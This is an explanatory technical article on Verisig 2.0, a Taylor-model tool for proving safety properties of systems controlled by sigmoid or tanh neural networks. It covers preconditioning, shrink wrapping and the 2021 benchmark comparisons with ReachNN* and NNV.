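# Verisig 2.0: verifying neural-network controllers with Taylor models

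## The problem and the first Verisig, 2018 to 2020

Verisig 2.0 is a software tool for proving that a physical system controlled by a neural network behaves as it should. The user supplies equations for the system, a trained network, a set of possible starting states and a property, for example that a car never gets too close to the one in front. The tool tries to prove that the property holds from every starting state in the set. The paper *Verisig 2.0* limits it to networks whose neurons apply one of two smooth, S-shaped functions: the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Radoslav Ivanov, Taylor Carpenter, James Weimer, Rajeev Alur, George Pappas and Insup Lee, all at the University of Pennsylvania, released the tool in 2021. Five of the six had built an earlier tool, Verisig, in 2018.

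### A car that must keep its distance

In one of the group's own test cases, from *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021), two cars are travelling along a straight road. The lead car is between 90 and 110 m along the road when it brakes suddenly. The car behind is between 10 and 11 m along, travelling at 30 to 30.05 m/s, and uses a neural network for cruise control. The network receives five numbers (a target speed, a desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed) and computes a thrust command through three hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons each. The task is to prove that the gap stays safe for the next 5 seconds.

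Engineers call the physical part, here the two cars, the plant. Differential equations describe it. The network reads its measurements y every T seconds and holds its output u until the next reading:

u(t) = h(y(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T,

where h is the function that the network computes. Plant and controller together form a closed loop, because each command changes the state that the network will measure next. The states that the loop can be in at time t, from any start in the initial set, make up the reachable set at t. A proof has to show that every one of these sets satisfies the property.

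Simulation can't do this because the initial set contains infinitely many states, and a thousand safe runs don't show what happens from the states between them. Checking the network alone isn't enough either. Many tools can prove that a network's output stays within some range when its inputs do, but it is generally unclear which range would make the loop safe, since the same thrust command can be harmless with 80 m of clear road and dangerous with 5 m.

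There is also no general method for getting an exact answer. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network and plant, whether the closed loop ever enters a target set. Their plant just copies the network's output into the next state. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers of ReLU neurons (a ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise). One pass through it carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose halting problem is undecidable. The loop reaches the target if and only if the machine's program halts. This proof needs ReLUs and a loop with no time limit, so it doesn't directly cover a tanh network over 5 seconds. But with complicated plants, the question is undecidable even without a controller. Even for a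 smooth network in isolation, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, could show decidability only for a single hidden layer under mild conditions, with deeper networks covered only if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

Tools therefore compute an overapproximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the whole overapproximation is safe, so is the true set, which completes the proof. If part of it is unsafe, the verdict is Unknown, because the car may crash or the computed set may be too loose.

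### Taylor models and the wrapping effect

Everything then depends on how a tool represents sets. Verisig uses Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f over a domain D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval, called the remainder, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The polynomial follows the function's shape and the remainder bounds whatever the polynomial misses. Two models over the same domain combine by these rules:

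(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)

(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂)

Int(p) stands for an interval that contains all values of p over D.

For x between −1 and 1, the models (1 + 0.5x, ±0.01) and (2 − x, ±0.02) have the sum (3 − 0.5x, ±0.03). To multiply them, we use the ranges of their polynomials, [0.5, 1.5] and [1, 3]. The product's remainder is ±(1.5 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02), which gives (2 − 0.5x², ±0.0602). Squaring this model increases the remainder to about ±0.244. Tools also cap the polynomial's degree to keep the computation manageable, and add the range of any higher-degree terms to the remainder. With a cap of degree one, the term −0.5x² in the product would be replaced by the interval [−0.5, 0], and the remainder would become [−0.5602, 0.0602].

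The polynomial is worth the extra work because it keeps track of how quantities depend on each other. If x lies in [−1, 1], subtracting x from itself as a polynomial gives zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both intervals represent the same x.

That loss of memory can also be seen geometrically. After a second of driving, the possible pairs of speed and distance might form a thin, tilted sliver, because a car that started faster has closed more of the gap. An upright box around the sliver consists mostly of states the car cannot reach, such as a high speed with most of the gap still left. A method that keeps only the box must carry those unreachable states through the next step and then draw another box around the results. Researchers call the resulting build-up of error the wrapping effect.

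Passing only the range of a network's outputs to the plant can ruin an analysis very quickly. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested this on Tora, a benchmark with four state variables in which a 300-neuron network controls a motor that rotates a mass. The initial set was a box just 0.01 wide in each variable. With only the output range, the error grew past tolerance after two control steps. The analysis completed all 20 steps when they instead passed a polynomial relating the output to the state.

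### The first Verisig: a network as a hybrid system

In 2018, good software already existed for plants without neural networks. Flow*, which Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan published in 2013, computes a chain of Taylor models, each enclosing all the states a system can occupy during one short time interval. It accepts hybrid systems, which follow differential equations within a mode and can jump between modes. Verisig rewrote the network as a hybrid system too, so that Flow* could analyse the whole loop.

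The rewriting starts from a property of the sigmoid: its slope is a quadratic function of its own value, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Let x be the weighted sum that enters a neuron, and define

g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−xt)).

Then g(0) = 1/2, and g obeys the differential equation g′ = x·g·(1 − g). At t = 1, g equals σ(x), the neuron's output. So a tool can start a variable at 1/2 and let it evolve under this equation for one unit of artificial time, instead of evaluating the sigmoid. Tanh satisfies a similar equation, since its derivative is 1 − tanh².

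Each layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons evolve together. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode. The jump computes the next layer's weighted sums and resets the neuron variables to one half and the clock to zero. The plant's clock is stopped while the network's modes run. After the last layer, the plant receives the network's output as its command and moves under it until the next reading. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables.

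Translating the network into a hybrid system adds no error. Overapproximation arises only when Flow* computes the hybrid system's reachable set. In the 2018 paper's small example, two sigmoid neurons receive one input between 2 and 3 and another between 1 and 2. All the weights are positive, so the smallest inputs give the smallest output and the largest inputs give the largest, and the output ranges from about 5.69 to 6.49. The hybrid system's exact reachable set is the same interval.

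Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on two closed loops. The first was Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each step incurs a small penalty that depends on how hard the controller pushes. By convention, a controller has solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 random trials. The group tried to prove that a network with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons would score at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They had to divide this interval into 13 pieces, because the network acts so differently from different starts that a single large set produced too much error. They verified twelve pieces, in 465 to 1,424 seconds each. For the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, the result was Unknown, which doesn't prove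 that the controller fails. But when the group looked there for a counterexample, they found that the car scores 88 from −0.6, a shortfall that an average over random trials can easily hide.

In the second loop, a quadrotor follows a planned path past obstacles. Its network, with two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons, imitates a slower optimising controller and picks one of eight actions at each of 30 steps. The aircraft had to stay within 32 cm of the plan from any start within 5 cm of it along two horizontal axes. Verisig verified all 16 pieces of the initial set, taking 647 to 3,534 seconds for each. The analysis was difficult because it had to follow both actions whenever the computed set straddled a boundary between them, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

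The published version of *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) appeared at a conference in Montreal that April. Within months, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) tested Verisig in *ReachNN* on six small plants, each with one sigmoid and one tanh controller. Verisig proved the goal for six of the twelve controllers, in 7 to 35 seconds, and returned Unknown for the others.

### Taylor series instead of integration

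Solving a differential equation for every neuron is a roundabout way to evaluate a known function. The journal version, which came out in December 2020, drops it. Ivanov and colleagues now build a Taylor model of each neuron directly:

1. Apply the neuron's weights to the incoming Taylor models, which gives a model of the weighted sum.
2. Bound that sum by an interval.
3. Expand the sigmoid in a Taylor series around the interval's midpoint.
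4. Bound the series' worst error over the interval with Taylor's theorem, which needs only limits on the next derivative.
5. Substitute the model from step 1 into the series.

In one worked example, the weighted sum z stays within 0.0914 of 0.1854. The sigmoid's second-order Taylor series around 0.1854 is roughly 0.546 + 0.248(z − 0.1854) − 0.011(z − 0.1854)². The sigmoid's third derivative lies between −0.1208 and −0.1157 on this interval, so the truncation error is at most 0.1208 × 0.0914³/6, or about 0.000015. A higher-order series would reduce the error further.

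The new version proved the same properties as the old one, mostly about ten times faster. A typical piece of the Mountain Car problem took half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. For the braking cars, the group split the initial set into 20 pieces along the lead car's position, and each piece took about 25 minutes, compared with over nine hours using the differential equations. The remainders were also smaller.

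Other groups got their polynomials by sampling. Dutta and colleagues run the network on sample inputs, fit a polynomial to the outputs by regression, and then compute a rigorous bound on the polynomial's error. ReachNN builds Bernstein polynomials from the network's values on a grid and bounds the error with a second, finer grid. This method allows any activation function, or a mixture, as long as the network's output can't change too abruptly, whereas Verisig can't handle ReLUs. ReachNN also verified six of the twelve sigmoid and tanh controllers, though not all the same ones, and took between 244 and 1,481 seconds for each.

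The trouble with grids is dimension. For a network with m inputs, Huang and colleagues divide the range of each input into

L·w·√m/δ

cells, rounded up, where w is the width of that range, δ is the tolerated sampling error and L is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the output can change as the input does. Let L = 1, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. Two inputs then need 142 cells each, about 20,000 samples in all. Four inputs need 1.6 billion. The Pennsylvania group's hardest test was a racing car that steers by 21 laser distance readings, and for 21 inputs the rule asks for some 10⁵⁶. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the total order of their polynomial grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

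Passing Taylor models through the neurons requires no samples, so extra inputs don't multiply the work as they do with sampling. The 2020 version handled the racing car problem in 40 pieces, usually in under an hour each.

But it did not control the remainder. Although a neuron's own truncation error may be tiny, as in the example above, the neuron also takes on the remainders of all its inputs, and remainders are plain intervals that cannot cancel. Suppose 20 tanh neurons each carry ±0.001 and the next layer gives each a weight of magnitude 0.5. Every weighted sum in that layer then carries ±0.01, and near zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, nearly all of it passes through. Two more layers like that make it ±1, as wide as the entire range of tanh. Errors seldom grow this fast in real networks, but any error that reaches the output enters the plant's equations, comes back in the next measurement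 and goes through all the layers again.

With the braking cars, Ivanov and colleagues found that the computed sets grew as they widened the range of starting speeds, while the true sets hardly changed. They dealt with this by cutting the initial set into smaller pieces by hand. When several variables are uncertain, this requires many separate proofs. Dividing the ranges of four variables into ten pieces each, for example, requires 10,000. Verisig 2.0 keeps the neuron-by-neuron method but works directly on the remainders, using two techniques from the study of differential equations, preconditioning and shrink wrapping.

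## How Verisig 2.0 keeps the error bounds small

Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz, of Michigan State University, invented both techniques in the early 2000s to compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. Their *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs* includes the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11 as an example. Such a calculation proceeds in short time steps, and the remainder from each step carries over to the next. Remainders carry over between the layers of a neural network in much the same way, so Ivanov and colleagues could adapt the techniques to networks.

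### What happens to the remainder inside a neuron

Suppose the weighted sum entering a sigmoid neuron has the Taylor model (p, I). The true value of the sum is then z = p + e, for some error e in I. Around a point a, the sigmoid's second-order Taylor series is

σ(z) = σ(a) + σ′(a)(z − a) + ½σ″(a)(z − a)² + truncation error.

Now substitute p + e for z. The terms without e form the neuron's new polynomial. The terms with e, together with an interval E that bounds the truncation error, form its new remainder:

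σ′(a)·I + σ″(a)·Int(p − a)·I + ½σ″(a)·I² + E

(The formula that Ivanov and colleagues print has σ″(a) where the Taylor series has ½σ″(a), apparently a slip.)

For a numerical case, let p range from 0.5 to 1.5, let the incoming remainder be ±0.01, and expand around a = 1.

| Term | Where it comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| σ′(a)·I | incoming error times the slope at a | ±0.00197 |
| σ″(a)·Int(p − a)·I | incoming error times the change in slope over the range of p | ±0.00045 |
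| ½σ″(a)·I² | incoming error squared | ±0.000005 |
| E | truncation of the series | ±0.00215 |

The slope term is hard to avoid because a sigmoid passes on part of any error in its input. The term with Int(p − a) depends on how tightly the tool can bound the polynomial. Doubling the width of that bound would double this term and increase the truncation error about tenfold.

Ivanov and colleagues identify the interval bound on the polynomial as a major contributor to the growth of remainders. They attribute this to the wrapping effect, in which bounding each quantity separately encloses the whole set in an axis-aligned box.

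### Preconditioning

If x₁ = 0.1a + 0.1b and x₂ = 0.1a − 0.1b, where a and b now stand for uncertain variables between −1 and 1, the possible pairs (x₁, x₂) form a diamond with its corners on the axes, 0.2 from the centre. Its area is 0.08. The upright box around it runs from −0.2 to 0.2 in both directions and has an area of 0.16, so half of the box is unreachable. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, a box along the new axes with sides of about 0.283 fits the diamond exactly.

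Preconditioning picks the new axes automatically. Write the weighted sums of a whole layer as one vector,

c + Mx + N(x) + I,

where x contains the uncertain variables, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The vector c holds the constants, the matrix M the linear coefficients, N the higher-order terms and I the remainders. Powers and products of numbers between −1 and 1 are never larger than the numbers themselves, so the linear part usually matters most for the shape of the set. The tool factors it as M = QR. Q is an orthonormal matrix, which rotates or reflects a set without stretching it, and R is upper triangular, with zeros below its diagonal. For the diamond, Q is 0.707 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and R is 0.141 times the identity.

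Multiplying Q by its transpose Qᵀ gives the identity, so the tool can split the layer's model into two:

- a left model, c + Qw, with no remainder
- a right model, w = Rx + QᵀN(x) + QᵀI, which holds everything else

The algorithm that Ivanov and colleagues give for a sigmoid network has eight lines:

1. Start with the Taylor models of the measurements.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 6 for each layer.
3. Apply the layer's weights and biases.
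4. Factor M and split the result into the left and right models.
5. Build a Taylor model of each sigmoid from the rotation Q alone, with w as the variable. There is no incoming remainder at this point, so the only error is the truncation error.
6. Substitute the right model for w. This turns the result back into a polynomial in x and brings the incoming remainder back in. The constants c enter here too, as Qᵀc.
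7. End the loop.
8. Return the models of the last layer, which describe the network's output.

Line 6 is printed with the remainder I where line 4 has QᵀI. This is probably a misprint, because the algebra requires QᵀI in both places. Suppose x₁ has a remainder of ±0.01, x₂ has none, and Q is the 45-degree matrix above. If the tool used the plain I in the rotated coordinates, rotating back would give x₁ a remainder of only ±0.007, which doesn't cover the original error. With QᵀI, rotating back restores the full ±0.01.

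Composing two Taylor models is safe only if the outer model is valid over the whole range of the inner one. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) shows what can happen otherwise. It inserts a model of cos x, which reaches 1, into a model of eˣ that is valid for inputs between about −0.69 and 0.69. At x = 0, the result is an interval from 2.339 to 2.662, which doesn't contain the correct value, e (about 2.718).

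The rotated box doesn't always fit as well as it does around the diamond. For x₁ = 0.1a + 0.1b and x₂ = 0.1b, M is already upper triangular, so Q is the identity and the axes don't rotate. The set has an area of 0.04, and the box has an area of 0.08. Sorting the columns of M from longest to shortest before factoring would tilt the axes and reduce the box's area to 0.06. Neher and colleagues describe this ordering as part of an older interval method by Lohner, but *Verisig 2.0* doesn't describe such a step.

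*Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) credits Makino and Berz with several kinds of preconditioning, including QR factorization. Another kind, parallelepiped preconditioning, uses the linear part itself as the left model. This would fit the slanted set above exactly, but the tool would have to invert M, which is numerically unreliable when M is close to singular. QR factorization avoids this problem because the inverse of Q is its transpose.

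Verisig 2.0 could also skip the substitution in line 6 and keep a chain of separate models, one per layer. Ivanov and colleagues decided against this because most of the variability would then be in the right-most model. Later layers would have little variability left to rotate, so preconditioning would become less and less effective after the first layer.

However, recombining can also widen the remainders. If both quantities in the diamond example have remainders of ±0.001, rotating them gives ±0.0014 along each new axis, and rotating back gives ±0.002, so the error doubles even though the set hasn't changed. Neher and colleagues saw the same effect in a small nonlinear example, where recombining nearly doubled the width of one remainder. After two time steps, their preconditioned remainder for the first variable was 2.7 times as wide as the one from the plain method.

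The benefit appears in longer calculations. Neher and colleagues also followed a linear system that rotates and contracts, with three variables starting between 0.999 and 1.001, up to time 100. The final bounds on the first variable were −9 × 10⁴³ and 9 × 10⁴³ with plain Taylor models, compared with 1.346 and 1.349 with QR preconditioning.

This is only indirect evidence for neural networks. A controller may have just two or three hidden layers, although the closed loop runs through them at every control step. Neher and colleagues also didn't recombine their models during integration, whereas Verisig 2.0 does so in every layer. Ivanov and colleagues tested preconditioning and shrink wrapping together, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

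### Shrink wrapping

Even with preconditioning, remainders can become large over a long run. Shrink wrapping removes them by moving the error into the polynomial, which usually makes the set a little larger.

A larger set can lead to tighter bounds later because errors in a polynomial can cancel, unlike those in a remainder. Suppose a state variable has the model 0.1a ± 0.002 and the controller subtracts half of it. The polynomial shrinks to 0.05a, but interval arithmetic adds the errors ±0.002 and ±0.001, so the remainder grows to ±0.003. If the tool first replaces the model with 0.102a, the same subtraction gives 0.051a. This halves the error along with the state, so the range is ±0.051 instead of ±0.053. Bünger (2017) makes a similar point about squaring in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, where a model with a separate remainder can allow a square to be negative but the wrapped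 model doesn't. However, Bünger notes that nobody has a full error analysis of why shrink wrapping works as well as it does.

The standard method has four steps:

1. Set the constant terms aside.
2. Multiply the model by the inverse of M, so that its linear part becomes the identity.
3. Bound the remainder and the nonlinear terms, and compute from them a factor q slightly above 1.
4. Multiply the original polynomial by q, drop the remainder and put the constants back.

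The factor in step 3 is

q = 1 + d / ((1 − (v − 1)t)(1 − s)),

where v is the number of variables and d bounds the remainder after step 2. The number s bounds the size of the nonlinear terms, and t bounds their partial derivatives. For the asteroid orbit, Makino and Berz put d at about 10⁻⁷ and both s and t at about 10⁻⁴, so the set grows by only about one part in ten million.

The theorem behind this formula is wrong. Bünger found sets that, when multiplied by q, no longer cover all their original points, let alone the remainder. One such set consists of the points (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. For a remainder of ±0.0052, the formula gives q = 2. The point (1, 0.25) is in the original set but not in the doubled one, because doubling a curved, off-centre set moves part of its edge inwards. Bünger also found counterexamples with arbitrarily small nonlinear terms.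 The corrected version stretches the range of the input variables instead of the output.

Verisig 2.0 avoids the problem with a simpler method. It computes an interval for each state variable and describes the resulting box with fresh variables. If a variable lies between 2 and 2.6, for instance, its new model is 2.3 + 0.3a, with no remainder apart from rounding errors. The box contains the old set by construction, so the method needs neither the theorem nor the inverse of M.

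Verisig 2.0 moves the remainder into the polynomial only when the remainder is larger than 10⁻⁶ and larger than 1% of the variable's total range. In the model 0.1a ± 0.002, the remainder is about 2% of the total range of ±0.102, so the model meets both conditions and becomes 0.102a.

With a single variable, the box doesn't enlarge the set at first, but with two it can enlarge it a lot. A remainder of ±0.003 on both quantities in the diamond, about 1.5% of their range, is enough to trigger the conversion. Before the conversion, the set has an area of about 0.085. The new models, x₁ = 0.203a and x₂ = 0.203b, describe an upright square with an area of 0.165.

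The conversion also loses the link between the two quantities. Before the conversion, their sum was 0.2a ± 0.006 and could not exceed 0.206. Afterwards, the tool has to allow for sums up to 0.406. The standard method would have kept the diamond almost unchanged, with q = 1.03, an area of 0.085 and a largest possible sum of 0.206.

Ivanov and colleagues accepted the box because in their initial experiments it caused no loss of precision compared with computing q from bounds on the derivatives, though they don't report figures. They warn that converting too often discards useful information, and they use the two thresholds to prevent this.

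The standard method also has a weakness that the box doesn't share. When a system contracts at different rates in different directions, its set becomes long and thin. M then approaches a singular matrix, and its inverse greatly enlarges the remainder. In a purely contracting system that Neher and colleagues tested, standard shrink wrapping without preconditioning ended with bounds of about ±10¹¹¹ on a quantity near 0.146. A controller that steers a plant towards a goal may well produce such thin sets.

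### Parallel computation and limits

The sigmoid models in line 5 can be built in parallel, because each neuron's model depends only on the inputs to its layer and not on the other neurons in the layer. A layer of 20 neurons can therefore use 20 cores at once. The network and plant computations still have to alternate at every control step, and the layers have to be processed in order, so a wide network gains more from extra cores than a deep, narrow one. Ivanov and colleagues built their network code alongside Flow*, which still handles the plant.

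Like its predecessor, Verisig 2.0 can't handle ReLUs, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero and so no Taylor series there. The network has to be fully connected and feedforward, meaning that every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer and nothing loops back. The user also has to know the plant's equations and how the measurements depend on its state. If a real car's braking doesn't match the equations, the proof doesn't cover it.

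### Controllers that run gradient descent

In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (April 2026), Le, McCandless and colleagues in Ivanov's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute adapted shrink wrapping to a different kind of controller. This controller plans several commands ahead and improves the plan by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the commands to reduce an objective function. It applies the first command, discards the rest and starts again from zero at the next control step.

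Le and colleagues treat the planned commands as extra state variables and each descent step as a step of a second, digital system inside the physical one. This makes the analysis much longer. In one of their test cases, a cart balances a pole for five seconds. The controller runs ten times a second and takes eight descent steps each time, or 400 in all. The gradient for a single command is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

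The box from 2021 works poorly here because its error increases sharply with the number of variables. Wrapping only the commands in a box would also remove their link to the physical state. The new method, digital shrink wrapping, keeps the polynomial and replaces each remainder with a term in a new variable. For example, a command with the model 0.1a ± 0.002 becomes 0.1a + 0.002z, where z is a new variable between −1 and 1. This preserves both the range and the link to a. Makino and Berz already described absorbing remainders with additional parameters in their 2008 slides, *Rigorous Higher Order Methods, The Demon of Darkness and Chaos*.

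The number of variables would quickly grow, so a reverse operation called shrink unwrapping bounds every term that contains the added variable z and moves it back into the remainder. Verisig 2.0 does this before it repeats shrink wrapping and before it passes a command to the plant. It also assigns temporary variables to the remainders of the future states that the controller predicts while planning.

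Le and colleagues tested the method on the cart and on a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, computing reachable sets for five seconds of motion towards the origin. The cart's sets diverged after it reversed direction unless the researchers used both digital shrink wrapping and the temporary variables. The quadcopter's sets stayed fairly tight with shrink wrapping alone. The starting sets were very small, with the cart's position varying by 0.1 mm and the quadcopter's by 0.02 mm along each axis. On one processor core, the quadcopter took 4,237 seconds and the cart 19,570 seconds, or almost five and a half hours.

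## The 2021 experiments

When Ivanov and colleagues introduced Verisig 2.0, they tested it on 10 benchmarks, each consisting of a plant, a set of starting states and a goal. Seven of the plants had two networks each and three had one, which makes 17 cases. The group also ran the faster 2020 version of the first Verisig and two tools from other groups, ReachNN* and NNV, on the same machine, which had a 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia graphics card (GPU).

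### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks, called B1 to B5 and Tora, come from the ReachNN paper by Huang and colleagues. (The reference number in the 2021 paper points to a different Huang, who worked on adversarial examples.) B1 to B5 are toy systems with two or three variables. B1, for instance, is

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁,

where u is the network's output. Every start with x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6 has to end up with x₁ between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.3. Tora, the rotating mass, has four variables.

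The other four problems are the braking cars, Mountain Car, the quadrotor and the racing car with its 21 laser readings. The group had earlier split these problems by hand into smaller pieces, and each starting set here is about as large as that of one piece. For example, the lead car starts within a range of 1 m instead of 20 m. Most networks have 20 neurons per layer, and the narrowest (16) and widest (200) are both for Mountain Car.

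For the braking cars, the goal changes from keeping a safe gap to having one variable end between 22.81 and 22.87 and another between 29.88 and 30.02. The paper labels these variables as positions, but they are probably the two cars' final speeds in m/s, because the lead car starts at 90 m and drives forwards.

### ReachNN* and NNV

ReachNN* is the 2020 successor to ReachNN. It uses the same sampled Bernstein polynomials and computes a new one at every control step, over a box around the current set. For a function f of one input between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree two is

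f(0)(1 − x)² + 2f(½)x(1 − x) + f(1)x².

If f is tanh, this polynomial is never off by more than about 0.041. ReachNN* has to find such a bound by sampling, so it measures the error at the centres of many small cells and adds an allowance for the rest of each cell. With 100 cells and a slope of at most 1, the allowance is 0.01, so the bound is about 0.051. Flow* then uses the polynomial and its error interval as the command to the plant. A GPU can process many samples at once because each needs the same short calculation, and Huang and colleagues measured speed-ups of 7 to 422 times over the original ReachNN.

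NNV, a Matlab toolbox developed mainly at Vanderbilt University, represents sets as star sets. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, define a star set as all the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients α satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. Applying a layer's weights only changes the centre c and the vectors v. A ReLU neuron then cuts the set in two where its input is zero, leaves the positive part alone and flattens the negative part to zero. Both parts are star sets again, so the result is exact, although the number of sets can double with every neuron.

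Sigmoid and tanh are curved and can't be split into a finite number of linear pieces, so NNV has to enclose their outputs in a larger set. For nonlinear plants, *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also switches from star sets to zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces. In the paper's test on a version of the braking cars with a ReLU network, NNV proved safety in under 10 seconds when the plant was linear and the lead car started at 29 to 30 m/s. All 13 cases that NNV was tested on in 2021 combine a nonlinear plant with a sigmoid or tanh network.

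The remaining four cases involve Mountain Car, the quadrotor and the racing car. Ivanov and colleagues modelled these as hybrid systems, which ReachNN* doesn't support. They list no NNV results for these cases either.

### What each tool proved

The table shows 10 of the 17 cases, with times in seconds. "3 × 100" means three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Case | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | First Verisig | ReachNN* | NNV |
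|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2, tanh 2 × 20 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| B3, sigmoid 2 × 20 | 36 | 47 | 98 | 130 | Unknown |
| B5, tanh 3 × 100 | 48 | 168 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| B5, sigmoid 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 | Unknown |
| Tora, sigmoid 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 | Unknown |
| Braking cars, tanh 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | Unknown | crashed | Unknown |
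| Mountain Car, sigmoid 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | – | – |
| Mountain Car, sigmoid 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | Unknown | – | – |
| Quadrotor, tanh 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | – | – |
| Racing car, tanh 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | – | – |
| **Proved, all cases** | 16 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 9 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The exception for Verisig 2.0 was B2 with tanh, which none of the four tools could prove. *POLAR* (2021), which introduces a later tool of the same name, reports a proof in 3 seconds, so the four tools failed because the sets they computed were too loose, not because of a fault in the controller.

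Some of the first Verisig's failures depend on how small a goal Ivanov and colleagues chose. In 2020, the tool had proved a safe gap for the braking cars from starting sets of about the same size. The new goal allows one car's speed a range of only 0.06 m/s, if those numbers are speeds. The group also changed the goal for B5 with tanh to a box of 0.05 by 0.02, about a twentieth of the original's area, and only Verisig 2.0 proved that case. Part of the new box lies outside the old one, so they may have changed the goal just because this network steers the system somewhere else. A small goal is a fair test of precision, but some of the cases reported as Unknown could have been proved with a larger one.

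### Where the speed-ups come from

The paper's abstract reports speed-ups of up to 21 times over the first Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN*. The first figure comes from B5 with sigmoid (1,063 seconds against 51) and the second from Tora with sigmoid (13,402 seconds against 50). Both use Verisig 2.0's time on 40 cores, and on one core the speed-ups fall to about 5 and 161 times.

Ivanov and colleagues argue that comparing times with ReachNN* is fair because ReachNN* uses a GPU. The first Verisig can't run in parallel, so the one-core times are a better measure of the new method's speed gain over the old one. Across the 11 cases that both versions proved, the median speed-up is 2.7 with 40 cores and 2.0 with one.

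Another problem is that the table row behind the figure of 21, for B5 with sigmoid, conflicts with a caption in the paper. The table lists a proof for both versions of Verisig, whereas the caption to a plot of their sets states that the goal is not reached. The system does reach the goal, since Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN* each proved that it does, but the caption leaves some doubt about whether the first Verisig proved it.

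Without that row, the largest speedup over the first Verisig is on the racing car, at 15 times with 40 cores and 14 times with one. This speedup is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier results. In 2020, most pieces of the racing car problem took under an hour each, but here a single run took more than 14 hours. Ivanov and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Other tools were sometimes faster than Verisig 2.0. The first Verisig took 33 seconds on the small Mountain Car network, while Verisig 2.0 took 48 on 40 cores. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the network being so small that the plant takes up most of the computation. On B5 with sigmoid, ReachNN* took 31 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 1.6 times as long on 40 cores and 6.3 times as long on one. B5 suits ReachNN*'s sampling because it has a large network but only three inputs. A bigger network makes each sample slower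 to compute but doesn't by itself add samples, while Verisig 2.0 has to build a Taylor model for each of the 300 hidden neurons.

Parallel computation helped most with wide networks. Going from one core to 40 made Verisig 2.0 about 3.5 times as fast on the 200-neuron Mountain Car network and on B5 with tanh, but only 1.07 times as fast on the racing car. If a share f of the work spreads perfectly over 40 cores and the rest can't be split, the speed-up is

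1 / ((1 − f) + f/40).

A speed-up of 3.5 corresponds to an f of about 0.73, and a speed-up of 1.07 to about 0.07. So for the racing car, nearly all the time goes to work that can't be split across the extra cores, presumably modelling the car's motion and its laser scanner.

### Tightness and network size

Ivanov and colleagues write that Verisig 2.0 produced tighter sets on all benchmarks. They support this with nine plots, each overlaying Verisig 2.0's sets on those of one rival and, in most cases, on simulated runs. On the braking cars, the first Verisig's sets are visibly looser. The group attributes this to its lack of preconditioning, since this network has more inputs than the toy systems' networks. On B1 with sigmoid, the sets from ReachNN* eventually start to grow fast, while those from Verisig 2.0 stay narrow, which the group credits to shrink wrapping. NNV's sets spread quickly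 in all three of its plots.

The plots cover six of the 10 benchmarks and leave out B3, B4, the quadrotor and the racing car. The paper gives no widths or areas for the sets, so readers can't tell how much tighter they are.

Another experiment used Mountain Car to examine how network size affects the remainder. Ivanov and colleagues plotted the remainder of the car's position over time for several network sizes. It dropped to zero wherever shrink wrapping removed it, and it grew much faster with larger networks. They warn that this comparison can mislead, because the remainder also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable set. Two networks can drive the car differently, and the same remainder may be harmless if the reachable set is wide but ruin the analysis if it is narrow. They left a rigorous study of network size for later.

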